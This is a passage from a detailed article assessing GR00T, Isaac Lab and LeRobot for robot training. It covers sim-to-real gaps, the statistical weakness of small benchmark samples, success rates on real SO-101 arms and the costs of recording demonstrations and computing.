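2μN ≥ 2.9

With μ = 0.5 in the simulator, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the real cup is wet and μ is only 0.3, the minimum is about 4.9 newtons. A policy that learned to squeeze with 3.5 newtons would succeed every time in simulation but drop the wet cup.

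Contact is hard to simulate even when the friction is right. A simulator calculates movement in short time steps, and forces can change abruptly within a step when two hard objects touch. A small error hardly matters when a robot puts an apple on a plate, but it can make a plug jam against the edge of a socket instead of going in.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. A cable or a shirt can bend almost anywhere, so the simulator has to track many points and account for the material's stiffness.

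Simulated images differ from real ones too. In NVIDIA's test of synthetic data, all five simulated datasets lowered Cosmos 3's score for videos of people, including the one made specifically to show people. The drops were small, 0.4 to 0.7 points, and NVIDIA says they occurred because simulators fail to reproduce subtle details of how people look and move.

One common remedy is to vary the simulation. If the friction changes from attempt to attempt, a policy that learns by trial and error has to find a grip that also works on slippery cups. In the apple example, NVIDIA randomly alters the brightness, contrast and colours of the images during training, which helps the policy handle unfamiliar lighting but not differences in friction.

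More accurate physics is another remedy. Isaac Lab 3.0, which Docca presented in November, lets users switch between two physics engines, NVIDIA's PhysX and the open-source Newton. Closer integration with Newton allows Isaac Lab to simulate cables, cloth and robot hands with many joints. In one of Docca's examples, a strawberry changes shape under a robot's grip.

Docca also reports that Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton trained up to 2.5 times as fast as Isaac Lab 2.3 with PhysX on a hand-manipulation test. Both the framework version and the physics engine changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from Newton. Faster training lets a robot practise with more variations in the same time, but it doesn't show how closely a simulated strawberry behaves like a real one.

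Developers can also fit the simulation to a particular place. Docca describes how the company MicroAGI uses AI agents to build and calibrate simulated scenes for a YAM arm that swaps Ethernet cables. The arm's policy, based on GR00T 2, is then trained in those scenes with reinforcement learning. Measuring the real cable and socket should give better results than guessing their properties, though the work has to be repeated when the equipment changes.

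LeRobot users may have to wait for some of these improvements. Anyone who follows Palma and Choghari's January guide as written will install Isaac Lab 2.3.0, the version Docca used as the slower baseline.

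## How well do robots trained with these tools perform?

In independent tests on real SO-101 arms, GR00T 1.7 has succeeded in a fifth to two-thirds of its attempts, depending on the tasks and how the testers trained it. Success rates based on few attempts are unreliable.

In NVIDIA's apple-to-plate example, the program prints a success rate of 1.0 after a single attempt. A robot that really succeeds only 2.5% of the time would produce the same printout in one test out of 40. More generally, if the true success rate is p, the robot succeeds in all of n attempts with probability pⁿ. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of p that makes this probability 2.5%:

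pⁿ = 0.025

For one attempt, p is 0.025. For 100 attempts, p is 0.025^(1/100), or about 0.964, so 100 successes out of 100 would be good evidence that the true rate is above 96%. The range is wider for a robot that sometimes fails:

| Attempts | Plausible true rate if all succeed | Plausible true rate if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% | – |
| 10 | 69% to 100% | 19% to 81% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 40% to 60% |
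| 1,000 | 99.6% to 100% | 47% to 53% |

For a robot that succeeds half the time, making the range ten times narrower takes about 100 times as many attempts. These ranges account only for chance, not for changes such as a different kitchen or a moved camera.

Most robotics papers test policies with few attempts. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 papers and found that they typically used 10 to 20 attempts per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), which tests GR00T 1.7 and other policies on a real Unitree G1, also uses 10 attempts per condition. Arkhangelskiy calculates that measuring one policy's success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 attempts, and that reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two policies takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of attempts. Comparing how long the policies take, as well as whether they succeed, gives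 more information per attempt. With that method, about 25 attempts per object were usually enough to tell GR00T N1.6 from ACT.

### NVIDIA's figures for GR00T 1.7

On its developer site, NVIDIA lists four improvements of GR00T 1.7 over N1.6: 10% on DROID-F0, 61% on DROID-F6, 5% on SimplerEnv Bridge and 2% on SimplerEnv Fractal. It doesn't give the underlying scores or the number of attempts, or say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If N1.6 scored 30% on DROID-F6, for example, a 61-point gain would take the new model to 91%, but a 61% relative gain would take it only to 48%.

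The gains between versions are small on SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real test set-ups, with a WidowX arm for Bridge and Google's robot for Fractal. ETHRC's *GR00T N1.6* describes a robotics club's test with the simulated Google robot. Before post-training, the model failed to pick up a Coke can in all 20 attempts. A version post-trained on recordings from that robot succeeded in all 20. For most users, post-training the model will matter far more than a difference of a few per cent between versions.

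NVIDIA gave more detail about the first GR00T model, N1, in 2025. On a real GR-1 humanoid, its success rate averaged 76.8%, compared with 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, a smaller model that NVIDIA trained from scratch. When both were trained on a tenth of the demonstrations, the averages were 42.6% and 10.2%. GR00T N1 therefore did almost as well with a tenth of the data as Diffusion Policy did with all of it, which is the best argument for starting from a pretrained model. But NVIDIA ran the test itself, with about 15 attempts per task by Arkhangelskiy's count.

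### What the simulated benchmarks measure

LeRobot users can run nine families of benchmarks with `lerobot-eval`, all of them in simulation. Seven are the most relevant to VLAs, and Hugging Face added six of those in version 0.6.0:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | Tabletop tasks, grouped by whether the layout, the objects or the goals vary, plus a group of longer tasks |
| LIBERO-plus | About 10,000 altered versions of LIBERO, with changes to lighting, camera position, wording and more |
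| RoboTwin 2.0 | 50 tasks for two arms, in heavily randomised scenes |
| RoboCasa365 | 365 kitchen tasks for a mobile robot, in 2,500 generated kitchens |
| RoboCerebra | Long tasks that chain three to six smaller goals |
| RoboMME | Memory, such as counting repetitions or keeping track of a hidden object |
| VLABench | Knowledge and reasoning, from physics questions to making coffee |

LIBERO is the oldest and best known of these. Hugging Face's earlier check of GR00T N1.5 gave these scores for each group of tasks:

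| LIBERO group | LeRobot's GR00T N1.5 | NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial (layout varies) | 82% | 92% |
| Object (objects vary) | 99% | 92% |
| Long (longer tasks) | 82% | 76% |
| Average | 87.7% | 86.7% |

(In its post of October 2025, Hugging Face printed 76% as NVIDIA's average. That is the score for the long tasks, and Hugging Face's documentation has the correct figure.)

A high LIBERO score is limited evidence that a policy will work well in other conditions. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) reviews earlier work in which policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell below 30%, or even to zero, after modest changes to the test. It also cites a policy that scores 95.1% with only 540,000 parameters, compared with GR00T's 3 billion. In another study it cites, a policy given a code for the task number instead of the written instruction did nearly as well as the best published results.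 A policy can apparently get a top score by recognising which practised task it faces and repeating the right movement, without understanding the words. LIBERO-plus is therefore more useful for choosing a model, because it tests changes that also happen in a home.

### Tests on real robots

Independent researchers have compared GR00T with other VLAs on real robots in several studies from 2026. Four of them used the SO-101:

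- *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) covers 12 tasks, including stacking blocks, inserting a tool in a toolbox and folding a towel with two arms. Each policy had 50 demonstrations and about 30 attempts per task.
- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, put the arm in a photographer's light box and tested 10 tasks, such as putting bread on a plate, opening a toy oven and pressing a button a given number of times. They then changed details such as the colour of the plate. They used LeRobot's versions of the models, so their results are the most directly relevant to LeRobot users. NVIDIA's academic grant programme paid for part of the work.
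- Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026), in *Spa-Bench*, tested whether policies understand descriptions such as "the smallest object" or "the third object from the left". They collected 1,200 demonstrations and ran each of the three main policies 900 times.
- Hickok trained policies only on demonstrations from a simulator, then ran them on a real arm in a room that was not in the training data.

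Other tests used different robots. Arkhangelskiy had a Franka arm move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. *LM-X* (2026) compares models on seven tasks with four kinds of robot. *ε̃* (2026) studies whether the random noise that a VLA starts from biases its movements, and includes 10 real-world tasks with five attempts at each. *LM-X* and *ε̃* both use GR00T and pi0.5 as baselines for their own methods.

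| Test | GR00T version | Attempts per policy | GR00T | pi0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ArmnetBench v0.1* | 1.7 | About 360 | 29.4% | 47.6% | 18.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, practised tasks | 1.7 | 150 | 42% | 53% | 39% |
| Huang and colleagues, altered tasks | 1.7 | 120 | 35% | 39% | 47% |
| Tien-Smith and colleagues, practised descriptions | 1.7 | 120 | 67.5% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Tien-Smith and colleagues, new combinations | 1.7 | 300 | 44.3% | 40.7% | 52.0% |
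| Hickok, trained in simulation | 1.7 | 45 | 24% | 18% | 16% |
| *ε̃* | 1.7 | 50 | 28% | 40% | – |
| *LM-X* | 1.7 | 140 | 50.7% | 36.4% | – |
| Arkhangelskiy, items placed within 30 seconds | N1.6 | About 165 | 51% | 47% | – |

The clearest difference is in ArmnetBench, where pi0.5 beat GR00T by 18 points over about 360 attempts each, a gap that chance alone is very unlikely to produce. Huang and colleagues also found pi0.5 ahead on practised tasks, but they warn that their three rounds of testing don't establish a significant difference. In LM-X, GR00T led by 14 points. Most of the other gaps between the two models are small enough to be chance.

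SmolVLA did worse, succeeding in 15% of attempts in ArmnetBench and 29% on Huang and colleagues' practised tasks. For someone with an SO-101 who wants the highest success rate, pi0.5 seems the safer first choice, and MolmoAct2 is worth trying when the instructions or objects will vary. GR00T may have more of an advantage on larger robots, since NVIDIA built it mainly for humanoids. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026), GR00T N1.6 was the best of five models at steering a mobile robot in familiar conditions, ahead of pi0.5 and SmolVLA. None of the five performed well when commands contained numbers that had not appeared in training.

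### Why one model gets such different scores

Some tasks are harder than others. In ArmnetBench, GR00T put eye drops in a basket in 67% of attempts and a ring on a peg in 60%, the best result of any policy on the ring task. None of the seven policies tested, including GR00T, ever pushed a cable into its holder. Tasks with the same name can also differ between studies. GR00T folded the towel in every attempt in tests by Huang and colleagues, who used one arm, but in only 13% of attempts in ArmnetBench, which used two.

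Training choices can matter even more than the choice of model. Tien-Smith and colleagues post-trained GR00T 1.7 in two ways on the same demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 81 of 120 attempts when they froze the language layers, as NVIDIA does in its example, but in only 25 when they trained the whole model. That difference of 47 percentage points is larger than the gap between GR00T and pi0.5 in any of the tests above. A model's low score may therefore reflect the testers' settings, and an SO-101 owner who gets poor results could check which layers they trained before switching to another model.

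The starting noise can also affect success rates. The corrections proposed in ε̃ raised GR00T's success rate from 28% to 60% and pi0.5's from 40% to 68%, with the same demonstrations. Fifty attempts are enough to make an improvement of this size convincing, though the researchers tested their own method.

ArmnetBench also had practical problems. One front camera was out of position for every policy except MolmoAct2, some objects wore out, and operators decided when to end a failed attempt. The camera problem may have lowered the other policies' scores, but the set-up is unlikely to explain why MolmoAct2 scored only 18.9%.

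Some shared models were published without a success rate. Robocurve's *GR00T N1.7* (2026) is a version of GR00T 1.7 post-trained on 2,130 episodes that SO-101 owners had shared on the Hub. Robocurve measured how closely the model predicts the actions in episodes left out of training, but had not run it on a robot or in a simulator before publishing it.

### Moving the camera by two centimetres

Huang and colleagues tested how sensitive policies are to the set-up by repeating three tasks with pi0.5 and ACT. They either turned off the light box and used ordinary room lighting, or moved the wrist camera 2 cm to the left. The results for pi0.5 were:

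| Task | Standard set-up | Light box off | Camera moved 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 100% | 73% | 40% |
| Put all the blocks in a box | 47% | 13% | 0% |
| Press a button a given number of times | 27% | 7% | 7% |

They didn't repeat this test with GR00T, but Arkhangelskiy found a similar weakness in GR00T N1.6. Swapping the sides of the camera and the bins changed how much of the work it completed by 22 points. Anyone who bumps a camera between recording and running should put it back exactly where it was, or record some demonstrations with the camera in several positions.

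Rewording the instructions also lowered some success rates. Tien-Smith and colleagues tested simple instructions such as "Move the crushed Coke can into the bowl", then reworded them. GR00T's success rate fell from 81.7% to 70.0%, while those of pi0.5 and MolmoAct2 stayed the same. The test used only 60 scenes, so GR00T's drop may be partly due to chance. When the instruction identified the object by its position or size, rewording lowered the success rates of all three models.

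### How the robots fail

Robots that can move an object often choose the wrong one. Tien-Smith and colleagues gave GR00T two kinds of instruction for the same 120 scenes. When the instruction named the object, the robot succeeded in 81.7% of attempts. When the robot had to work out which object was meant, for example the can closest to a toy aeroplane, it succeeded in 41.7%. The movement was the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from interpreting the instruction.

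These tasks combined familiar objects and instructions in new ways. For example, in training the robot had moved a white cup and followed instructions about other upside-down objects, but it had never been asked for the upside-down white cup. In the test, it faced one upright and one upside-down white cup. The three policies failed 77 attempts of this type, and in 75 of those they took the wrong copy of the requested object.

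The policies also rarely stayed still when they should have because no object matched the instruction's description, for example when every cup was the right way up. GR00T, pi0.5 and MolmoAct2 each moved in all 20 of their attempts. On new counting tasks, which required them to leave an exact number of objects in the bowl, they failed all 150 attempts, almost always by doing nothing.

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, attribute other failures to the SO-101's hardware, including loose joints, imprecise motors and delays. They didn't test GR00T, but they tested four other policies on four tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 20 attempts for each task. Pi0.5 succeeded in 56% of attempts, Wall-X in 51%, ACT in 34% and SmolVLA in 33%. In most failures, the arm lost its grip or repeated the same movement without making progress.

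Yu and Qiu also counted how often each policy recovered from an error. Pi0.5 recovered 8 times out of 26, and SmolVLA once out of 31. This difference helps explain why pi0.5 did much better at the longest task, packing several snacks into a box (55% against 10%). It also suggests that recording corrections with LeRobot's DAgger mode could help most on long tasks.

### From the simulator to the real arm

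Hickok ran the same trained policies in simulation and on a real SO-101, with the objects in matching positions. GR00T 1.7 succeeded in 25 of 45 simulated attempts but only 11 of 45 real ones. The largest drop was on tasks with a bin. When the task was to put a single object in the bin, GR00T succeeded in all nine simulated attempts and three of nine real ones. According to Hickok, this was largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily pushed it out of place.

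The simulator was still useful for comparing policies. Five policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot, although the simulator overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. Five policies and 45 attempts are too few to guarantee that the rankings would match for other policies.

More real data gives better results. Hickok also post-trained GR00T N1.6 on real demonstrations drawn from a set of about 4,400, and the model succeeded in 552 of 906 real attempts (61%). When it failed with familiar objects, it had mostly put the right object in slightly the wrong place. With new kinds of object, it more often chose the wrong one or failed to grasp it.

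The best system in Hickok's test combined GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, with a VLA called Galaxea 0.5. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to locate objects and move the arm, and Galaxea did the grasping. Together they succeeded in 64% of real attempts, compared with 53% for Galaxea alone and 24% for GR00T 1.7. The combination handles spatial instructions much better, since the language model can work out where "between the razor and the toy fire truck" is before the arm moves. But it is too slow for tasks with moving objects, such as parts on a conveyor belt. A typical attempt took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for GR00T, and the time limit didn't count the pauses while the language model was processing.

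### Do laboratory tests matter to a factory?

Tests such as putting bread on a toy plate may be a poor guide to factory work. Factories are easier in some ways, because operators can fix the cameras and lights in place, use identical parts and collect thousands of demonstrations of one task. But factory work also requires speed and reliability, which these tests rarely measure. A robot that handles 100 parts an hour with a 95% success rate fails on five an hour, and somebody has to deal with those.

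Arkhangelskiy's test is the closest of these to industrial work, because moving items between bins is a common warehouse job. He post-trained every policy on the same 449 demonstrations, and the operator didn't know which one was running. GR00T N1.6 and pi0.5 both averaged about 77 seconds per item, too close to tell which was faster. This average counts each unrecoverable failure, such as an item dropped outside the bins, as 240 seconds. A person controlling the same arm remotely took 10.5 seconds, about a seventh as long. The operator had to stop GR00T and pi0.5 for safety in 4.2% of runs each, and SmolVLA in 18.6%.

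The policies did poorly on tasks that resemble assembly-line work. In LM-X, no policy could push the cable into its holder. GR00T 1.7 inserted a battery in 35% of attempts, and pi0.5 did so in 50%.

In April, NVIDIA described GR00T 1.7 as "factory-floor ready" on the grounds that its commercial licence allows companies to use it in production, for tasks such as packaging and inspection. The licence is not evidence of how reliably robots perform those tasks.

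NVIDIA also names companies that are adopting its robotics platform, including 1X, Agility, Schaeffler and Skild AI, but these partner announcements don't measure performance. NVIDIA says the companies are integrating "components" such as Isaac Teleop, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, so a company can be on the list without running GR00T on any robot. Stanford, ETH Zurich and other research institutions are listed because they "will be experimenting" with the tools. NVIDIA doesn't report how many parts any of these robots handle in a shift or how often a person has to step in, which a factory manager would need to know. It does report 95% success for GR00T 2 after five demonstrations per task, but it measured this in its own tests, not on a customer's production line.

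## Do the tools make robot training cheaper?

The July tools can save some setup work, but there is little evidence that they lower the total cost of teaching a robot a task. The most direct claim of savings came from the technology news site IT Brief, which said in a summary line that developers could cut training and data-collection costs. NVIDIA only called robotics resources costly and fragmented, and didn't estimate how much money any of the tools would save.

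### What users pay for

The cost of teaching a robot one task is roughly

C = H + N·t·w + G·p + T + S

H is the price of the hardware. N is the number of demonstrations, t is the operator's time for each one, including putting the cup back and repeating bad attempts, and w is the operator's hourly wage. G is the number of GPU hours, and p is the price of each one. T is the cost of testing, and S is the cost of engineers' time for installing software and getting the tools to work together.

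Most of the tools could lower one of these costs and raise another:

| Tool | Could lower | Could raise |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T 1.7 | Number of demonstrations | Computing, because it needs a large GPU |
| Isaac Teleop | Operator time per demonstration | Set-up, because users install it separately |
| Cosmos 3 (promised) | Number of demonstrations | Computing, and time spent checking generated data |
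| LeRobot's shared format and commands | Set-up | – |
| Training in Hugging Face's cloud | Hardware | Computing, because users pay by the minute |
| Recording corrections | Number of demonstrations | Operator time, because someone has to watch the robot |
| Reward models | Testing | Computing |

### Pricing one training run

nvkartik's super_chatton run for an SO-101 used 100 episodes (about 41 minutes of recording) and 5 hours and 49 minutes on one H100.

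The operator's working time is unknown. This estimate uses one minute per episode, with 25 seconds for recording and 35 seconds for resets and failed attempts. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports a slightly faster 48 seconds per demonstration, including resets. The recruitment site OpenTrain advertised $30 to $55 an hour for a robot teleoperator in the United States. At $40 an hour, recording the 100 episodes would cost about $67 in wages.

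The training costs less than that. In mid-October, the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run would cost $21 at the median advertised price and $25 at $4.29 an hour, the highest single-H100 rate in Lambda's *AI cloud pricing*. Hugging Face's own cloud doesn't offer an H100 for training jobs, but its *Pricing and Billing* lists the older A100 at $2.50 an hour and the newer H200 at $5.00.

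GPU prices have been unstable. In September, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that H100 rents had risen from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in a month. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that they rose again in the last week of November. But the September increase would add less than $4 to the cost of this training run.

The table adds testing and set-up to the estimate, then repeats it for 400 demonstrations, the number in NVIDIA's apple-to-plate example. The second estimate assumes the larger dataset needs four times as much training.

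| Cost | Assumption | 100 demonstrations | 400 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | One minute each, at $40 an hour | $67 | $267 |
| Computing | H100 at $3.53 an hour | $21 | $82 |
| Testing | 100 attempts of one minute, at $40 an hour | $67 | $67 |
| Set-up | One day of an engineer's time, at $75 an hour | $600 | $600 |
| Total, without hardware | | $755 | $1,016 |

On a first task, one day spent fixing software problems costs more than everything else combined. A second task with 100 demonstrations costs only $155 because the software already works. Shared formats and commands therefore help beginners most, while someone who teaches a robot many tasks benefits more from a model that needs fewer demonstrations.

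The computing cost could be lower still. Hugging Face's *Compute HW Guide for LeRobot Training* says imitation learning typically needs 5 to 10 passes through the data, whereas nvkartik's run made 17. With 5 to 10, the GPU would cost $6 to $12. But NVIDIA's larger set-up for the apple example uses eight L40S processors for four to eight hours, which would cost $94 to $188 at Hugging Face's rates.

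nvkartik published the training error but no success rate, so none of these totals can be treated as the price of a working robot. $155 may be enough if the policy places objects correctly nine times out of ten. If it succeeds only three times out of ten, the user may have to record another 300 demonstrations, or may find that the first 100 were fine and a training setting was wrong.

Longer tasks also cost more to record. For *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators spent 64 person-hours, including preparation, resets and breaks, recording 600 demonstrations. That is 6.4 minutes of work per demonstration, 2.4 of which were spent recording. At $40 an hour, 400 such demonstrations would cost about $1,700.

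### Why an hour of robot data takes several hours

In the super_chatton estimate, an hour of finished recordings costs about $98 in wages, which is probably too low. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the labour for an hour of teleoperated data at $290 in North America and cites a quote of $117 for the same amount from China. At $290 an hour, the 41 minutes in super_chatton would cost $198 instead of $67.

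Operators spend much of their time on things that never reach the dataset. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that teleoperation took two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour. Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot* that, as he understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training.

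This limits how much Isaac Teleop can save. If a VR controller let the operator move the arm twice as fast, each episode in the example would shrink from 60 seconds to about 48, because the operator would still have to put the objects back. The recording cost would fall from $67 to about $53. On an SO-101, that saving would pay for about 11 minutes of an engineer's time, and installing Isaac Teleop probably takes longer.

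China has the clearest market for robot data. In November, *具身数采隐性账本高昂* (喻琰, 2026) reported that an hour of teleoperated data cost 500 to 1,000 yuan, or roughly $70 to $140 at 7 yuan to the dollar. Data from portable devices that don't need a robot cost 100 to 200 yuan.

Sellers may be losing money at those prices. In *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, insidecm estimated costs using figures from AgiBot, a Chinese robot company with a large data-collection site. One busy station there produced about 200 clips a day, averaging 10.7 seconds each, for a total of 36 minutes of data. At that rate, wages and the robot's loss of value cost 740 to 890 yuan per hour of data. But the site averaged about 6.6 minutes per robot per day, which raises the cost to between 3,990 and 4,800 yuan per hour. The second estimate is less certain because AgiBot may have recorded more data than it disclosed. Neither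 estimate includes rent or quality checks.

Data buyers also pay for processing and computing. Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told The Paper that processing first-person video costs about as much as recording it. An unnamed expert put preparation at 500 to 700 yuan, against about 100 for recording, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). Li also warned that a company may spend 20 to 30 times the cost of an hour of data on computing before finding out that the hour was badly chosen. That ratio applies to companies that train large models. In the super_chatton example, computing costs about a third as much as recording.

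Skilled operators can save money by recording data that is easier to learn from. Huang Yongtao of Ant Group's robotics company described a parcel-picking task in which some operators moved slowly and hesitated, and the robot learned to stop halfway. The team solved the problem by having its fastest operator record a few hundred new demonstrations. No headset or model in LeRobot replaces the practice operators need to become this skilled. They may get plenty of it on the job. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that one man spent up to eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee.

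An operator can spend less time on each trajectory by supervising several robots at once. In *Zetta-RSR*, one person supervised four robots that were already running a trained policy and collected 600 more trajectories in six to seven hours, which is less than a minute of work per trajectory. LeRobot's DAgger mode also collects data while a policy runs, but someone with one robot has to watch it the whole time and gets a quarter as much data.

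Generating data can remove the need for an operator. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, produced 100 simulated episodes of a task for about $1.06 each, including the cost of setting up the simulation. That is less than their estimate for teleoperation on a two-armed robot, but more than the 67 cents per episode in the SO-101 example. Generated data therefore saves little when the arms are cheap and the tasks are short.

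### Arms, headsets and humanoids

Hardware prices vary far more than computing prices. Robotics Center (2026) lists prices for laboratory arms and tracking gloves. eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (2026) covers the cheapest two-armed platform from the Chinese company Unitree, and Live in the Future gives a starting price for Unitree's G1. The price of Leju's Kuavo humanoid comes from a company filing that insidecm examined. 越十三's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026) reports what the American company Agility plans to charge for its Digit humanoid.

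| Hardware | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| SO-101 arm, parts only | €225 |
| Pair of Manus gloves | $2,500 to $5,000 |
| Unitree R1-D, a two-armed platform for developers | From $4,290 |
| Unitree G1 | From $16,000 |
| Franka FR3 arm | $30,000 |
| Leju Kuavo humanoid, average in 2025 | 308,100 yuan (about $44,000) |
| Agility Digit | $200,000 |

For an SO-101, a VR headset replaces a leader arm that costs about as much as the follower. The headset saves money only if the user already owns one or can get one for less than the arm. Isaac Teleop also needs a Linux computer with an NVIDIA GPU, so someone who has neither the headset nor the computer would pay much more than a leader arm costs.

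Demonstrations are a minor expense for a company that buys a Digit. Deployment costs $20,000, and software and maintenance cost $36,000 a year. Including the purchase price, the five-year total is about $400,000. Even $10,000 spent on demonstrations would be only 2.5% of that. The company should care more about how often the robot stops working. 越十三 notes that no customer has yet published its spending, working hours and savings together for the same project.

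### How many demonstrations does pretraining save?

Starting from a pretrained model usually reduces the number of demonstrations needed. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), a model first trained on other simulated kitchen tasks did about as well as one trained from scratch on three times as many demonstrations of the new tasks. In *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025), a policy pretrained on human video succeeded in 77.0% of simulated attempts after 20 demonstrations, while one trained from scratch succeeded in 70.5% after 50. The reduction was even larger in NVIDIA's own test of the first GR00T, where a tenth of the data was almost enough.

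How much a threefold reduction in demonstrations would save depends on the robot. Someone who needs 100 demonstrations instead of 300 would save $133 at the SO-101 rate of 67 cents each, or about $850 with the longer tasks in *Zetta-RSR*.

The best evidence for SO-101 owners comes from a test on a real arm. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, used LeRobot to teach an SO-101 to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. He trained four policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations. GR00T was not among them, but the comparison between ACT, which starts from scratch, and the pretrained pi0.5 is still useful:

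| Demonstrations | ACT | pi0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 25 | – | 28 of 40 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | About 70% |

Pi0.5 was clearly better with few demonstrations, but it stopped improving at about 70% success, and ACT was ahead at 100 demonstrations. Choosing pi0.5 would therefore save a user who needs 70% success at most 75 demonstrations, worth $50 in the example above.

The larger model costs more to train, which offsets some of that saving. Cowling's pi0.5 runs took about 10.5 hours each on an A100, or $26 per run at Hugging Face's rate. Based on Hugging Face's rough training times, an ACT run of the length he used would cost $4 to $11 on a smaller GPU. Pi0.5 would still be cheaper overall, but by no more than about $35. Someone who needed the robot to succeed nine times out of ten would have done better with ACT and an extra hour or so of recording.

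Cowling tested one task with one operator, in dimmer light than in the demonstrations. He also kept the number of training steps fixed, so pi0.5 trained on each demonstration fewer times as the dataset grew, and longer training might have improved its best result. When Yu and Qiu tested SO-101 policies with 100 demonstrations per task, pi0.5 beat ACT by 22 percentage points. Their tasks were more varied and some were longer, and pretraining may help most on such tasks.

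A bad setting can cost more than either model saves. Cowling first trained pi0.5 with LoRA, which saves memory by updating only a small set of added parameters, and the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. When he fully trained the part of the model that produces actions, it succeeded in 130 of 200. Another policy, Diffusion Policy, hardly ever moved until he cut the first few seconds of the recordings, when the operator was sitting still. A beginner could easily respond to either failure by recording another hundred demonstrations.

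### Did the new GR00T reduce the number?

LeRobot users may need more demonstrations for short tasks with GR00T 1.7 than they did with GR00T N1.5. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) post-trained several models on the four groups of LIBERO tasks and ran each saved version 400 times in simulation. The table gives the best success rates with 50 demonstrations for each group of ten tasks, or about five per task.

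| LIBERO group | GR00T N1.5 | GR00T 1.7 | pi0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 73.0% | 60.5% | 94.2% |
| Object | 69.5% | 59.2% | 86.2% |
| Goal | 51.2% | 46.0% | 73.8% |
| Long | 24.5% | 30.0% | 66.5% |

The gap was wider with 25 demonstrations. On the Object tasks, N1.5 succeeded in 46.5% of attempts and GR00T 1.7 in 8.0%. The difference almost disappeared with the full datasets of roughly 400 demonstrations, but GR00T 1.7 still took 4,200 training steps to pass 90% on the Spatial tasks, compared with 2,600 for N1.5.

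Pi0.5 needed by far the fewest demonstrations. On the long tasks, it did better with 25 demonstrations (63.5%) than GR00T 1.7 did with 100 (52.0%). LeRobot has included pi0.5 since October 2025, so a user who mainly wants to record fewer demonstrations may have had the better tool before July.

These results might not apply to a real arm. The training settings may also have worsened GR00T's results. Chand and Villa Floran set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to a tenth of nvkartik's, and they made only six or seven passes through the small datasets. GR00T 1.7 might do better with more training, which would cost a few dollars.

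GR00T may let users rent a cheaper GPU, because it performed well in Chand and Villa Floran's tests even with its vision and language layers frozen, which saves memory. GR00T 1.7's success rate hardly changed, at 97% on the Spatial tasks and about 90% on the long ones, while Pi0.5 dropped from 98% to 47% on the long tasks. Hugging Face estimates that without freezing, GR00T needs 24 to 40 GB of memory even with small batches, while ACT needs 2 to 6 GB and can train on a laptop with a suitable GPU.

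### Who is likely to save money

Someone starting with an SO-101 will probably save the most from LeRobot itself. Its single installation, dataset format and set of commands could easily eliminate a day of work, which was by far the largest item in the estimate. LeRobot already offered most of this saving before July.

The shared format also lets users train a second policy on the same demonstrations for a few dollars to a few tens of dollars in computing, plus the cost of testing. The best policy varies a lot between tasks, so being able to switch cheaply may save more money than any single model does.

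GR00T 1.7 is more likely to save money on a humanoid, because each demonstration takes longer and the robot is expensive. Training a policy for so many joints from scratch would also be hard. But a humanoid's owner may save just as much with another pretrained model, and most direct cost comparisons use small arms or simulation.

Testing will remain expensive either way. Cowling recorded about an hour of demonstrations, then spent 17 days running 1,340 scored attempts to compare his policies. At a minute each, those attempts would cost nearly $900 in wages, six times as much as recording his 225 demonstrations. Most users need far fewer attempts, but anyone who skips testing to save $67 won't know whether the rest of the money was well spent.

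### A fair comparison

To test whether the July tools lower costs, researchers could recruit 30 people with similar experience and give each an SO-101. Ten would use LeRobot 0.5.1 with GR00T N1.5 and a leader arm. Ten would use version 0.6.0 with GR00T 1.7 and Isaac Teleop. The last ten would also use version 0.6.0 with GR00T 1.7, but with a leader arm, to separate the effect of the new model from that of the headset.

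Everyone would teach the robot the same three tasks and stop when they believed it succeeded 90% of the time. They would log every hour of installation, recording and troubleshooting, and every hour of GPU time, including failed runs. Somebody who didn't know which tools they had used would then test each policy 100 times, with the objects in new positions. If a policy fell short of 90%, the person who trained it would resume work and keep logging hours.

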